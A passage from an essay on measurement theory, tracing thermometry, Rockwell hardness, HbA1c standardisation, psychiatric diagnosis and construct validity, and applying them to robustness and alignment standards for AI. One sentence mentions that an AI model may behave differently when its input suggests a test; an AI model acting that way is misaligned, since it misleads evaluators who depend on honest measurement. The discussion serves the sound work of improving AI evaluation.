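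Repeating a procedure does not necessarily improve it. In Fahrenheit's case the results converge because the vessel has a limited effect on the mixture. More broadly, temperature became measurable because methods that worked in different ways gave similar results. One example is the freezing point of mercury, which no mercury thermometer can determine by itself. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, recounts how Claude Pouillet combined an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which uses the electric current from two joined metals. They all indicated about −40°C. Each instrument could have been wrong, but it is hard to see why instruments that rely on expanding air, expanding alcohol and an electric current would all be wrong by the same amount.

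Some instruments did not agree with the rest. The potter Josiah Wedgwood estimated the heat of furnaces by measuring how much pieces of clay shrank in them. *The Problem of Coordination* (2025), which applies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's account to temperature, reports that Wedgwood's scale read too high and scientists abandoned it. A strict operationalist could not have called the scale mistaken, because operationalism defines a quantity by the method used to measure it.

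Van Fraassen describes coordination through two questions: what counts as a measurement of temperature, and what is temperature? Neither can be answered before the other, so scientists worked on both together. Regnault could not explain why a gas thermometer works, as we can with modern physics, but he could see that air thermometers agreed with each other better than mercury ones did. Van Fraassen considers each step justified if it made theory and instruments fit together better.

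A critic can reply that instruments may agree and still be wrong, because they may all have the same bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* acknowledges this problem and also gives the realists' answer, that different procedures often agree because they respond to the same facts. That answer is persuasive in thermometry because the instruments had so little in common. It would be much weaker for five AI tests that all consist of multiple-choice questions.

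Eran Tal's work belongs to a third approach, the model-based account, which separates what an instrument shows from what people conclude about the object. The height of the mercury is an indication, and "the water is at 80 degrees, give or take half a degree" is an outcome. To infer the outcome from the indication, people need a model of how the thermometer, the water and the surroundings affect each other. The Royal Society's committee faced this problem when it noticed that the mercury in a thermometer's stem may be cooler than the mercury in the bulb. Someone who ignores the stem and someone who corrects for it will get different temperatures from the same column of mercury. On this account, a good measurement has to fit what people already know about the quantity and agree with the outcomes from other instruments and models.

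Some uncertainty remains even with a perfect thermometer. If the air near the ceiling is two degrees warmer than the air near the floor, "the temperature of the room" could mean either temperature or anything between them. This is definitional uncertainty, which comes from an incomplete definition of the quantity being measured. People can reduce it only by defining the quantity more exactly, for example as the temperature one metre above the floor in the middle of the room.

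"The robustness of the recogniser" has a great deal of definitional uncertainty, and a standard that specifies the recordings removes most of it.

### Whether alignment could follow the same path

*On Inventing Temperature and the realness of properties* is a review of Chang's book by a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It says that capability and alignment lack good measures, and that it is not straightforward to know how to validate a measure of them. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds that AI evaluation often relies on ad hoc benchmarks without the kind of theory that supports measurement in physics and psychology.

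One argument among alignment researchers is that the hard and valuable part of making something measurable is discovering a dependable pattern, before building an instrument around it. When two objects touch, the one with the higher thermometer reading cools and the other warms up, so the readings predict what will happen across a huge range of cases. Suppose someone had instead tried to automate the measurement of heat by having people touch things, collecting their descriptions, and training a neural network to imitate them. Even if the network did this very well, science would have gained little. Some proposals for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, similarly train a network to imitate people's explanations of parts of another network.

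The objection is that temperature and weight are properties of physical systems whose laws we understand, while nobody knows comparable laws for alignment. Measuring how well a system's behaviour matches what people want might first require a clear account of human values, which we don't have.

I think this objection is half right.

 

Makers sold thermometers long before anyone knew the laws of thermodynamics, and those laws came partly from work with thermometers, so a property that lacks such laws today may still become measurable. But early makers could rely on some regularities. Fluids rose when things felt hotter, and a thermoscope in melting ice kept returning to the same height. Mercury expands the same way whether or not anyone is reading the scale, while an AI model may behave differently if something in its input suggests a test.

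Supporters of the analogy can also reply that alignment as a whole may be the wrong thing to measure. People have to discover which properties are natural to measure. As *The Problem of Coordination* notes, thermometry helped scientists separate temperature from heat, which ordinary speech conflates. A bath holds far more heat than a cup of tea, even when the tea is at a higher temperature. Standards committees have less freedom to change what they measure, because a law already specifies which terms they must cover. If research showed that "robustness" was four unrelated properties, the AI Act would still require robustness.

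*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) is more hopeful. It cites thermometers as an example of how people refine a measure and the concept behind it together, and discusses car safety alongside them. The car industry first blamed accidents on drivers, then began to judge cars by their "crashworthiness", and European rules later extended that idea to the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. These were improvements, but of a different kind from Regnault's. He dropped mercury because its readings conflicted, whereas comparing instruments could not have settled whether to include pedestrians, since that was a decision about whose injuries should count.

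Tal similarly doubts that repeated refinement will settle whether questionnaires on well-being and quality of life measure the right thing, even though it settled this for physical quantities. His reason is that the question is partly ethical for these questionnaires, and the answer can vary with the setting. Honesty seems likely to raise the same difficulty, since people disagree about whether a tactful omission is dishonest. The drop in a recogniser's accuracy in noise is closer to a physical quantity.

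For robustness, at least, testers could look for a regularity without waiting for a theory. They could rank a dozen speech recognisers by how much worse they perform with a television on, rank them again by how much worse they perform when speakers wear masks, and compare the two lists. If the order stayed much the same, including for accents and cheap microphones, they would have something like a thermoscope. If each disturbance produced a different order, a single robustness score would be like a thermometer whose readings depended on the type of glass, and testers would have no good reason to think it measured one property.

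## Quantities fixed by a prescribed procedure

Even if the speech recognisers ranked differently under each disturbance, a committee could still publish a television test, and buyers might find it useful. Engineers have relied on a measure of this kind, Rockwell hardness, for about a century. It is a procedure-defined quantity, meaning that it is only the result of a prescribed test. A car's official emissions figure, which comes from driving a fixed cycle, is similar.

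Some of these quantities are useful and others are misleading, depending mostly on whether anyone has connected the result to something people care about outside the test and whether people can change the procedure when they find a fault in it. Metal hardness, a blood test for diabetes and psychiatric diagnosis differ greatly in both respects.

### A dent in a piece of steel

In 1919, Stanley Rockwell was working in a ball-bearing factory and wanted a quick way to test the hardness of the rings that the balls run in. *Rockwell Hardness Measurement of Metallic Materials* (Low, 2001), a NIST guide, describes the test he invented as the most common one for accepting metal products. The test measures only how far a point sinks into the metal, whereas "hard" in ordinary speech covers resistance to scratching, denting and wear.

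For hard steel, testers use the C scale. A machine presses a diamond cone into the surface with a light force, roughly the weight of ten kilos, and measures how deep the tip has gone. This light push gets the tip past dirt and small flaws. The machine then raises the force to the weight of 150 kilos, holds it, goes back to ten, and measures the depth again. If h is the difference between the two depths in millimetres, the hardness is

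HRC = 100 − h / 0.002

A difference of 0.08 mm gives a hardness of 60, and a difference of 0.10 mm gives 50.

Nothing in the steel corresponds to the 100 or the 0.002. A lighter load would make a shallower dent and give the same steel a higher number, so testers treat each combination of point and load as a separate scale. ASTM, an American standards body, recognises thirty of these scales. Some use a ball instead of the cone, and the formula for the ball scales with heavier loads starts from 130.

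Timing matters too, because metal creeps under a load and a longer hold makes a deeper dent. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) sets out the international definition of the C scale in *Rockwell Hardness HRC Scale Definition*, which fixes the hold at five seconds, the radius of the diamond's tip at 0.2 mm, and the temperature at 23°C. An experiment could show how much the number changes after ten seconds, but not that five seconds is correct. Low, Gettings and colleagues accept this in *Rockwell Hardness*, writing that the quantity "is not a fundamental physical property of a material".

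A Rockwell reading can still be wrong. The definition refers to what an ideal machine would show, and a real machine may have a worn spring or a chipped diamond. Laboratories find such faults by testing metal blocks of known hardness. Rockwell hardness therefore has the physical half of a standard, which robustness lacks. But unlike a reference weight, a hardness block can't expose a bad procedure, because a national laboratory assigned the block's number by following the Rockwell procedure as exactly as it could. The block can show only that a machine departs from that procedure.

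AI testers could easily make an equivalent. A national laboratory could keep a frozen copy of one speech recogniser, run the official television test on it, and send the software to other laboratories. A laboratory that got a different result would know it had made a mistake. Software would also have an advantage over steel, whose hardness varies slightly across each block. But matching results would not show whether the television test has much to do with robustness.

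Agreeing on a procedure is harder than it might seem. Low reports that, at some hardness levels, a tester can shift a result by half a point in either direction while keeping the forces within the permitted limits. Some equipment manufacturers believed that most American machines would fail a check of their individual parts, because people had adjusted one part to cancel an error in another. Such a machine may give correct readings on the reference blocks but incorrect ones on a different metal.

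When NIST built its own C scale in the 1990s, it found that the scale American industry had been using was different, most of all for the hardest steels. Some companies had to buy new diamonds before their machines would pass. NIST's scale agreed well with those of other countries, though a comparison in 1999 still found significant differences among the national laboratories. Steel has no true hardness on the C scale apart from the procedure that defines it, so the laboratories could resolve these differences only by agreeing on a more exact definition and following it more closely.

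### Why the scales convert badly

Engineers often want to compare a Rockwell number with a result from another hardness test, such as Vickers, which measures the size of the dent instead of its depth. ASTM International's *Standard Hardness Conversion Tables for Metals* (2019) lists equivalent values but advises engineers to avoid converting test data whenever possible. The tests respond to different combinations of a metal's properties, so an equation that works for brass may fail for steel, and the alloy and heat treatment can also affect the conversion. ASTM gives no confidence limits for the errors because it considers the variation too wide.

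Valve Magazine (2008) found contradictions between two of the tables for steel. One equates 61.5 on the Rockwell A scale with 248 Vickers, and the other equates it with 240. The magazine asked which was correct. On Bridgman's strict view, neither has to be correct, because no law of nature connects the two tests for every kind of steel.

Bridgman's caution is useful in practice here. An engineer who orders steel at 60 HRC names the test in the order, as Vessonen recommends, because HRC stands for Rockwell hardness on the C scale. Devices that bounce a small hammer off the metal can also display a Rockwell number, but they calculate it from a correlation. Low recommends reporting which kind of device produced the number.

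Engineers rely on the test because it is fast and cheap, leaves only a small mark, and usually doesn't require a highly skilled operator. The number also correlates with useful properties such as tensile strength (how hard one must pull the metal to break it) and resistance to wear. Suppose a bearing maker finds that rings at 60 HRC last for years and rings at 50 wear out within months (the figures are invented). The maker can reject the softer rings without any theory of what hardness is. If the correlation failed for a new alloy, the maker would find out when bearings wore out too soon.

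Some of the procedure's limits come from outside its definition. If a sheet of metal is too thin, the dent affects the metal all the way through and the support underneath changes the reading. Low calls such results erroneous. Testers reject them because they want to learn about the sheet alone.

### Sugar in the blood

Diabetes raises blood glucose, which over the years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. A single glucose reading varies with the patient's last meal, so doctors also measure glycated haemoglobin, or HbA1c, which forms when glucose attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Red cells live for around 106 days. According to English and Lenters-Westra in *HbA1c method performance*, the result mostly reflects the glucose level of the last 30 to 60 days.

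In the 1980s, HbA1c results differed widely between laboratories. Some laboratories measured all the haemoglobin that had sugar attached, while others measured only some forms of it, and their methods also detected different impurities. The standard deviation between laboratories was more than 20 per cent of the average result. If the average for a blood sample was 8 per cent, a laboratory could report 6.4 or 9.6 without being unusual. *Discrepancy in HbA1c Measurements Performed at Different Local Laboratories* (Nørgaard Jensen, de Fine Olivarius and colleagues, 1993) compared results for 66 Danish patients and found that 97 per cent of the local figures were lower than those from a central laboratory. A patient's result could therefore seem to improve just because the patient had changed clinics.

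In 1993 the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), a nine-year American study, showed that patients' risk of complications was closely related to their HbA1c. This gave doctors a reason to aim for particular values. But a doctor whose laboratory didn't use the trial's method of measuring HbA1c couldn't compare a patient's result with the trial's values.

The Americans' solution was to make everyone's results match those of the DCCT. The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program, now known only as NGSP, began this work in 1996. According to NGSP's *Background*, a committee of clinical chemists had recommended the DCCT's method as an interim reference while others looked for a better one. The equipment was still running because researchers were still following the trial's patients.

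Laboratories had already tried calibrating their instruments with a common sample of prepared blood. This failed for some methods because preparing the blood changed it in ways that affected their readings. NGSP therefore had manufacturers compare their methods with the reference method on fresh blood and adjust them until the results agreed. The approach worked very well. In a 2022 NGSP survey, no group of laboratories using the same method was off by more than 0.26 percentage points on average.

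Up to this point HbA1c was a lot like Rockwell hardness. The reference was a procedure, and people chose it because a particular trial had used it. They knew that it also counted some substances other than HbA1c. This did surprisingly little harm, because a patient measured at 7 per cent had about the same risk as the trial's patients measured at 7 per cent, as long as the error stayed steady.

### When chemists defined the molecule

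English and Lenters-Westra distinguish harmonisation, which brings different methods into agreement, from standardisation, which also ties them to a reference method and a well-defined substance. NGSP had achieved only harmonisation. European law required manufacturers to trace their results to a higher reference, and in the mid-1990s the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) set out to provide one.

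Its working group began by defining the molecule. NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* gives the definition as haemoglobin with glucose irreversibly attached to the start of one or both of its beta chains, which are two of its four protein chains. Chemists isolated this form and the form without sugar, then mixed them in known proportions to make reference samples whose HbA1c content they knew before testing. They also developed two reference methods. Both use an enzyme to cut the haemoglobin into pieces, and then one counts the relevant pieces by mass and the other by how they move in an electric field.

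The new results were 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower than NGSP's because the reference methods left out the other substances, which the older procedure had included by mistake. The chemists could identify these substances, and two physically different methods supported their findings, which is the kind of evidence Bridgman wanted before calling something real.

NGSP gives an equation for converting between the systems. The IFCC reports its results in millimoles per mole, the number of HbA1c molecules for every thousand molecules of haemoglobin:

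NGSP (%) = 0.09148 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.152

For a result of 53 mmol/mol, the multiplication gives 4.848, and adding 2.152 gives 7.0 per cent. But 53 in a thousand is 5.3 per cent, so the older scale reads 1.7 points too high by the IFCC's definition. Japan and Sweden had their own schemes, whose equations would have given 6.6 per cent in Japan and 6.1 in Sweden for the same blood.

These equations work far better than the hardness tables. Hoelzel, Weykamp and colleagues (2004) compared the systems in *IFCC reference system for measurement of hemoglobin A1c in human blood* and found a firm and reproducible link between them. For the Swedish scheme, a straight line accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation in results. This is probably because all the methods respond mainly to the same molecule, and whatever else they measure differs between them by a fairly steady amount. Each hardness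 test responds to a different mixture of properties, and the mixture changes with the metal.

The better definition did not automatically make the new numbers better for doctors. A patient whose result fell from 7.0 to 5.3 only because the scale changed might think the treatment was working. In 2007 the IFCC recommended its present unit partly to prevent such confusion. The United States kept the NGSP percentages because its treatment guidelines and the evidence on complications used them. Several other countries switched to the IFCC unit or report both. The equation lets doctors apply the trial's findings to either number, and NGSP now checks its system against the IFCC's.

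Even a perfect HbA1c measurement is only a proxy for a patient's glucose. NGSP warns that any method will give a misleadingly low result for someone recovering from heavy bleeding, whose young red cells have had less time to collect sugar. In a study of 507 people that NGSP describes, HbA1c accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in average glucose. An HbA1c of 7 per cent corresponds to an average of about 154 milligrams per decilitre, but some patients will be well above or below that. Doctors know about the exceptions because they can also measure glucose directly.

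### Diagnosis by committee

Psychiatrists diagnose depression or schizophrenia from what patients say and do, because they rarely have anything like a blood test. In the 1960s they often reached different conclusions about the same person. Around 1970, researchers showed recorded patient interviews to psychiatrists in the United States and Britain. Most of the Americans diagnosed one of the patients with schizophrenia, but almost none of the British did.

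The wording of the rules was part of the trouble. The second edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) described depressive neurosis as excessive depression in reaction to an inner conflict or to an event such as a loss. Clinicians had to judge how much was excessive, and whether they found an inner conflict depended on their theory of the mind.

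A task force under Robert Spitzer replaced such descriptions with lists of criteria in the third edition, DSM-III (1980). A person had a major depressive episode if, for at least two weeks, they had low mood or had lost interest in nearly everything, along with at least four of eight further symptoms, such as poor sleep or loss of energy. For most disorders the criteria left out causes, because psychiatrists didn't know them and couldn't agree about them. A psychoanalyst and a specialist in brain chemistry could now make the same diagnosis and still disagree about what caused the illness. The task force chose to require four symptoms rather than three or five, much as the hardness test's designers chose to hold the diamond in the steel for five seconds.

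The main aim was to get clinicians to agree, which is a matter of reliability. Simply counting how often they agree can be misleading. If two clinicians each diagnose a rare disorder in 5 per cent of patients, picking the patients at random, they will still agree about 90.5 per cent of them, mostly because both say no. Researchers therefore use kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

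Here p₀ is the proportion of patients on whom the clinicians agree, and pₑ is the proportion on whom they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*Psychometric properties of the German version of the clinician-administered PTSD scale* provides figures for calculating kappa. Interviewers assessed 87 people twice for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They found it both times in 55 people and neither time in 21, so the two assessments agreed for 76 of the 87, or 87.4 per cent. They diagnosed 59 people at the first interview and 62 at the second, and at those rates unrelated interviews would still have agreed for about 57.6 per cent of people. Kappa is therefore (0.874 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or 0.70.

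In 1979, Spitzer and colleagues reported encouraging figures from the DSM-III field trials. For the main classes of disorder in adults, kappa was 0.78 when two clinicians saw the patient together and 0.66 when they held separate interviews. More than thirty years later, in the field trials for DSM-5, PTSD had a kappa of 0.67, but major depression had only 0.28. If each clinician diagnoses depression in a fifth of all patients, a kappa of 0.28 means that only about 42 per cent of the patients diagnosed by the first clinician will also be diagnosed by the second. With a kappa of 0.67, it would be about 74 per cent.

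*The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* recounts that critics took the low kappa figures as a sign of failure. But the committee had hardly changed the criteria for depression since 1994, so the new wording can't explain much of the fall. In the DSM-5 trials, the two clinicians saw the patient separately and worked more or less as they normally would, whereas some earlier figures came from clinicians who had heard the same answers in the same room. Kappa depends on who applies the criteria and how they conduct the interview, as well as on the criteria themselves.

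### How the categories hardened

Even if the clinicians had agreed perfectly, they could still have been sorting patients into groups that don't correspond to any real illness. The DSM-III task force knew this, and the manual's introduction stated that it did not assume each disorder was a separate entity with sharp boundaries.

Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, argued in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (2010) that people had come to treat the DSM's categories as real things rather than convenient groupings. Scientists who wanted a grant to study depression selected patients who met the DSM criteria. Drug companies ran their trials on the same groups, and regulators approved drugs for them. The resulting evidence was already sorted into the manual's categories, so researchers had little chance of noticing a pattern that cut across them, a situation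 Hyman called an epistemic prison.

He had evidence that the boundaries were in the wrong places. Many patients qualify for several diagnoses at once, and family and genetic studies find that some inherited risks raise the chance of more than one disorder. Patients with the same diagnosis also vary widely. Under DSM-5, major depression requires five of nine symptoms, including either low mood or loss of interest. That allows 227 combinations, and two people with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. If their illnesses also differ biologically, a researcher who averages their results may find nothing.

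The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler later described the mistake in terms that apply equally well to AI standards. In *DSM Disorders and Their Criteria* (2017), he argued that diagnostic criteria should index a disorder, meaning that they are fallible signs of it, and that psychiatrists had come to treat the criteria as the disorder itself. Earlier textbooks had described many features of depression that the DSM leaves out. Gillies's objection to operationalism applies here, because nobody can ask whether the criteria are good if they make up the whole disorder.

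NIMH responded with the Research Domain Criteria, a framework it began developing in 2009. Researchers who use it start from a function, such as the response to a threat or a reward, and study it through genes, brain circuits, behaviour and what people report about themselves. They may recruit patients with different diagnoses, or with none. NIMH hopes this work will eventually produce better categories, but the framework doesn't tell clinicians which diagnosis to give, and they still routinely use the DSM. The framework's own categories may also turn out to be wrong, since a committee of scientists had to choose which functions to include.

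Defenders of the DSM can point out that before 1980 one hospital's "schizophrenia" could be another's "manic depression", so doctors learned little about their own patients from a drug trial done elsewhere. Shared criteria let researchers combine trials and count how common disorders are in different countries. They also made Hyman's criticism possible, because scientists had to sort people in the same way before they could see that patients qualified for several diagnoses, or that genetic risks crossed the boundaries. These are good reasons to have a common procedure, but weaker reasons to keep it once the evidence is against it.

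### Links to outcomes, and the cost of changing the test

Rockwell numbers are useful because they help predict other properties of a metal. HbA1c has a stronger link to health outcomes, because the DCCT followed patients for years and recorded what happened to their eyes, kidneys and nerves. Psychiatric diagnoses also have some predictive value. Lithium helps many people with bipolar disorder, for example, so that diagnosis can guide treatment. But doctors prescribe the same antidepressants for depression, panic disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, so knowing which of these a patient has often helps less in choosing a treatment than the separate names suggest.

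A robustness standard would need a study more like the diabetes trial than a kappa study. Researchers could take recognisers with different scores in the television test, follow them in hospitals for a year, and count the wrong words that got into patients' notes. A strong relationship between scores and errors would make the score useful even if nobody could say what robustness is. Without such a study, laboratories could agree perfectly about the score and still not know whether it predicts errors in hospitals.

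Procedures also differ in how easily they can be corrected. The people who maintain the Rockwell test can change a detail without much disruption. Steel balls can flatten on hard metal, and NIST reports that its research was instrumental in ASTM's decision to specify tungsten carbide instead. Owners of the testing machines have to replace some parts and test new blocks, but the steel they have already sold is unchanged.

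HbA1c was harder to change because millions of patients and every treatment guideline depended on the numbers. The chemists made the change by running the old and new methods on the same blood until they could convert one result into the other. The trial had done something similar when it switched to a faster method partway through and kept comparing the two on samples the laboratories couldn't identify. Japan changed in stages. From 2010 it reported American values beside its own, calculated by adding 0.4 to each Japanese result, and by 2014 its clinics used only the American values.

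The DSM's committees have revised their criteria several times, and the DSM-IV field trials compared how many people would qualify for a diagnosis under each edition. The comparison shows how the total changes, but it provides no formula for how an individual patient's diagnosis changes. A patient may have a disorder under one edition and not under the next, and in the United States this can decide whether an insurer pays for treatment. Moving a boundary also makes it harder to compare new studies with old ones. These are good reasons for caution about revising criteria, but they apply whether or not the existing categories are good.

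A committee that wanted to replace the television test could run the old and new tests on saved copies of the same recognisers, including ones that had been in hospitals for years, and see which score better matched the errors that doctors had found. Psychiatrists can't make this kind of comparison, because they can't interview the patients of 1980 again with the criteria of 2013. But somebody has to keep the old software and the error records, and a company has little reason to hand them over once its product is certified.

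## How psychologists argue that a test measures what it names

The writer of an anxiety questionnaire has no direct count to compare scores with, unlike a committee that can count the wrong words in patients' notes. A psychiatrist's opinion is not an equivalent check, because the psychiatrist also infers anxiety from what people say and do, and could be wrong more often than the questionnaire.

The American Psychological Association ran into this problem in the early 1950s, when one of its committees was deciding what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl, later set out a general answer in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They accepted that some tests need no theory of what they measure. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle, for example, only needs the scores to predict who will do the job well. But when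 nobody accepts any single outcome or list of tasks as a full definition of the attribute, the tester has to argue for construct validity by making predictions.

### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl explained the method with an invented example that uses correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise together.

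Suppose students' scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Psychologists can use the scores to predict sweating without deciding what the questionnaire measures. But if its author says it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failing.

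If the questionnaire measures anxiety, its scores should also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are (0.45 in the example), with how badly the students think while receiving painful electric shocks (0.55), and with an established anxiety scale (0.68). If it measures ambition, its scores should correlate with career aims and social class, but in the example they hardly do. The author can now be fairly confident that the questionnaire measures anxiety, though a better rival explanation might still emerge.

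Cronbach and Meehl called the whole set of expected connections a nomological network. Its laws, often only statistical, tie a construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. "Anxiety" gets its meaning from its place in this network. The meaning is loose while the network has gaps, and Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychologists did not yet know precisely what anxiety is.

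Bridgman had wanted people to compare two procedures directly before treating them as measures of one thing. Cronbach and Meehl thought a theory could link the procedures instead. For example, physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, although no single procedure works on both.

A scale from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, shows why they did not want to define a construct by one test situation. Psychologists built the scale to identify psychopathic patients. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and nurses whose supervisors called them unafraid of mental patients. Clinicians who knew the scale could have guessed these results, but it would be absurd to define the attribute as a tendency to have hunting accidents.

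A correlation can be high enough to count against a test. Children's scores on an intelligence test should rise with age, but an item that correlated at 0.95 with age would be suspect, because it would hardly distinguish one ten-year-old from another. If coaching raises pupils' scores, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability unless they also do better at school, in which case the higher scores reflect a real improvement.

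Sometimes the evidence also puts limits on how much of the variation in test scores comes from the construct. The square of a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share. Suppose a psychologist defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that takes some creativity, then creativity tentatively accounts for at least 36 per cent. The resulting range, 36 to 84 per cent, is wide, but it is more informative than declaring that the test "is valid".

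A new test can come to be trusted over the judgments that first supported it, as thermometers came to be trusted over touch. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first earned trust because its scores tended to agree with schoolteachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists trusted the score and asked what was misleading the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl thought this was legitimate. A sceptic could reply that thermometers had much better support, because melting points and gas pressures also looked more regular when people used them.

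### When a prediction fails

Suppose a speech recogniser does well in the television test but makes many mistakes on a hospital ward. Perhaps the test doesn't measure robustness, or it does but the theory that robust recognisers cope with wards is false, or the study was run badly. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers blame the theory and change it, for example by splitting anxiety into several types, as long as they then collect new data to test the changed version. They warned that a test developer who keeps blaming the theory, and never works with a better one, is likely to end up deluded.

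They were stricter about people who use a test to make decisions. If the evidence is clearly negative, those people should not use the test until someone has reconciled it with the construct. While the evidence is incomplete, they can use a score to find things to look into, but not to justify a final decision about anybody.

Validation in public also requires people to use the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean attacking people, and another also includes repressed hostility, the same study may convince one of them that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. Without prescribing a test, a standards committee could write down what it expects of a robust system in various conditions, so that researchers would at least be testing the same claim.

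Psychologists have cited this advice more often than they have followed it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack finds that few researchers use such networks to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Two traits and two methods

Trochim points out in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that the idea of a network came without a procedure researchers could follow. Campbell and Fiske (1959) supplied one in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They started from the fact that every test combines a trait with a method. For example, someone who tends to agree with whatever a questionnaire says will score high on any scale where "yes" earns points, whether it is about anxiety or ambition.

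To separate the two influences, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table. In this invented example, students fill in questionnaires about their own anxiety and ambition, and their friends rate them on both traits.

| | Anxiety, questionnaire | Ambition, questionnaire | Anxiety, friends | Ambition, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, questionnaire | (0.90) | | | |
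| Ambition, questionnaire | 0.35 | (0.85) | | |
| Anxiety, friends | 0.55 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Ambition, friends | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, found by repeating each measure. The convergent evidence is the correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait, which are 0.55 for anxiety and 0.50 for ambition, both well above zero.

For discriminant evidence, the researcher checks whether different measures of the same trait correlate more strongly than measures of different traits. The anxiety questionnaire correlates at 0.55 with friends' ratings of anxiety, but at only 0.35 with the ambition questionnaire and 0.10 with friends' ratings of ambition. If all the correlations had been about 0.50, there would be no reason to think that the tests measure two traits.

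Anxiety and ambition correlate at 0.35 and 0.30 when both are measured by the same method, but at only 0.15 and 0.10 when one is measured by a questionnaire and the other by a friend's rating. The traits are the same each time, so the extra 0.20 probably comes from the shared method.

Real tables usually looked worse. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated each other's honesty and courtesy, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The two measures of honesty correlated at only 0.12. The classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy correlated at 0.74, almost as high as the reliability of either rating, as if the children had formed one overall opinion of each classmate and given it as both ratings.

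The word-association test was partly to blame, because its reliability for honesty was only 0.38, and an unreliable measure can't correlate highly with anything. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

0.12 / √(0.80 × 0.38) ≈ 0.22

So even error-free versions of these two "honesty" measures would have had little in common.

A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with tests of other traits. Parts of a 1930s test of "social intelligence" correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. These figures gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

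Campbell and Fiske found better data in a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the three teammates they had lived with for six days. The self-ratings correlated with the teammates' ratings at 0.46 for assertiveness and 0.14 for "unshakable poise". Campbell and Fiske called these results typical of the best that psychology could offer for ratings of personality.

They define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. Regnault's comparison of air thermometers was closer to a check of reliability, while Pouillet's use of three different kinds of instrument was closer to a check of validity. Researchers have to judge how different two methods are. If the students often tell their friends how nervous they feel, the friends' ratings partly reflect the students' own opinion of themselves, and the 0.55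 in the invented table is weaker evidence of validity than it looks.

A standard that prescribes one test for one property produces only one bracketed figure in such a table. To fill in the rest, someone has to measure robustness in another way and also measure a property that is supposed to differ from robustness, such as accuracy in a quiet room.

### From a score to a decision

Cronbach and Meehl had remarked that people validate an inference from a test's scores, not the test itself. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, based a unified theory of validity on this idea in 1989. He treated validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take. That judgment included evidence about a test's content and about how well it predicts an outcome.

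Messick described two main ways a test can go wrong. It may leave out part of the construct, as when a robustness test covers televisions but ignores masks. Or its scores may depend on something outside the construct, as when a maths test is worded in such a complicated way that good mathematicians who read slowly do badly.

Messick also included the consequences of using a test in his account of validity, which started a long argument. Suppose a selection test turns away most immigrants. He wanted people to find out why, and did not treat the result alone as proof that the test is invalid. The result is evidence against the test if needlessly difficult wording caused it, but not if the applicants lack a skill that the job requires. Even then, an employer may have reasons to choose differently.

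James Popham, who had worked on educational testing for years, agreed that people should study the consequences of using a test but objected to making them part of validity. If border guards use an accurate thermometer to keep out harmless travellers, the policy may be bad, but the thermometer still measures temperature. Popham seems right about cases like this, where everyone can separate the reading from the policy. The two are harder to separate when a score has a name like "ready for school" or "robust enough for hospital use", because the name already implies something about what will happen if people act on the score.

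Michael Kane turned Messick's broad judgment into a list of things to check. From 1992 he argued that a tester should write out every inference between a performance and a decision, and support each one separately. In a driving test, the examiner has to record the learner's mistakes correctly (scoring). The result should be about the same on another route with another examiner (generalisation). People who drive well beside an examiner should also drive well alone, at night and in the rain (extrapolation). Giving a licence to everyone above the pass mark should be a sensible policy (decision). Even excellent evidence about the examiners would not justify granting licences if learners drove quite differently once they were alone.

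The same inferences connect a television test to a hospital's decision to buy. A second laboratory can check the scoring, and tests on new television recordings can check the generalisation. But the hospital relies mostly on extrapolation from recordings in a laboratory to masked surgeons on a ward, and a laboratory can't provide evidence for that by repeating its own test.

Kane asked for more evidence when a claim is more ambitious. Someone who reports only an average score on tasks of a certain type can stop at generalisation. This is fair and fits Vessonen's advice to keep the test's name attached to the result. But it also lets a cautious developer defend a modest claim thoroughly while buyers go on assuming a much larger one.

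### Whether the attribute exists

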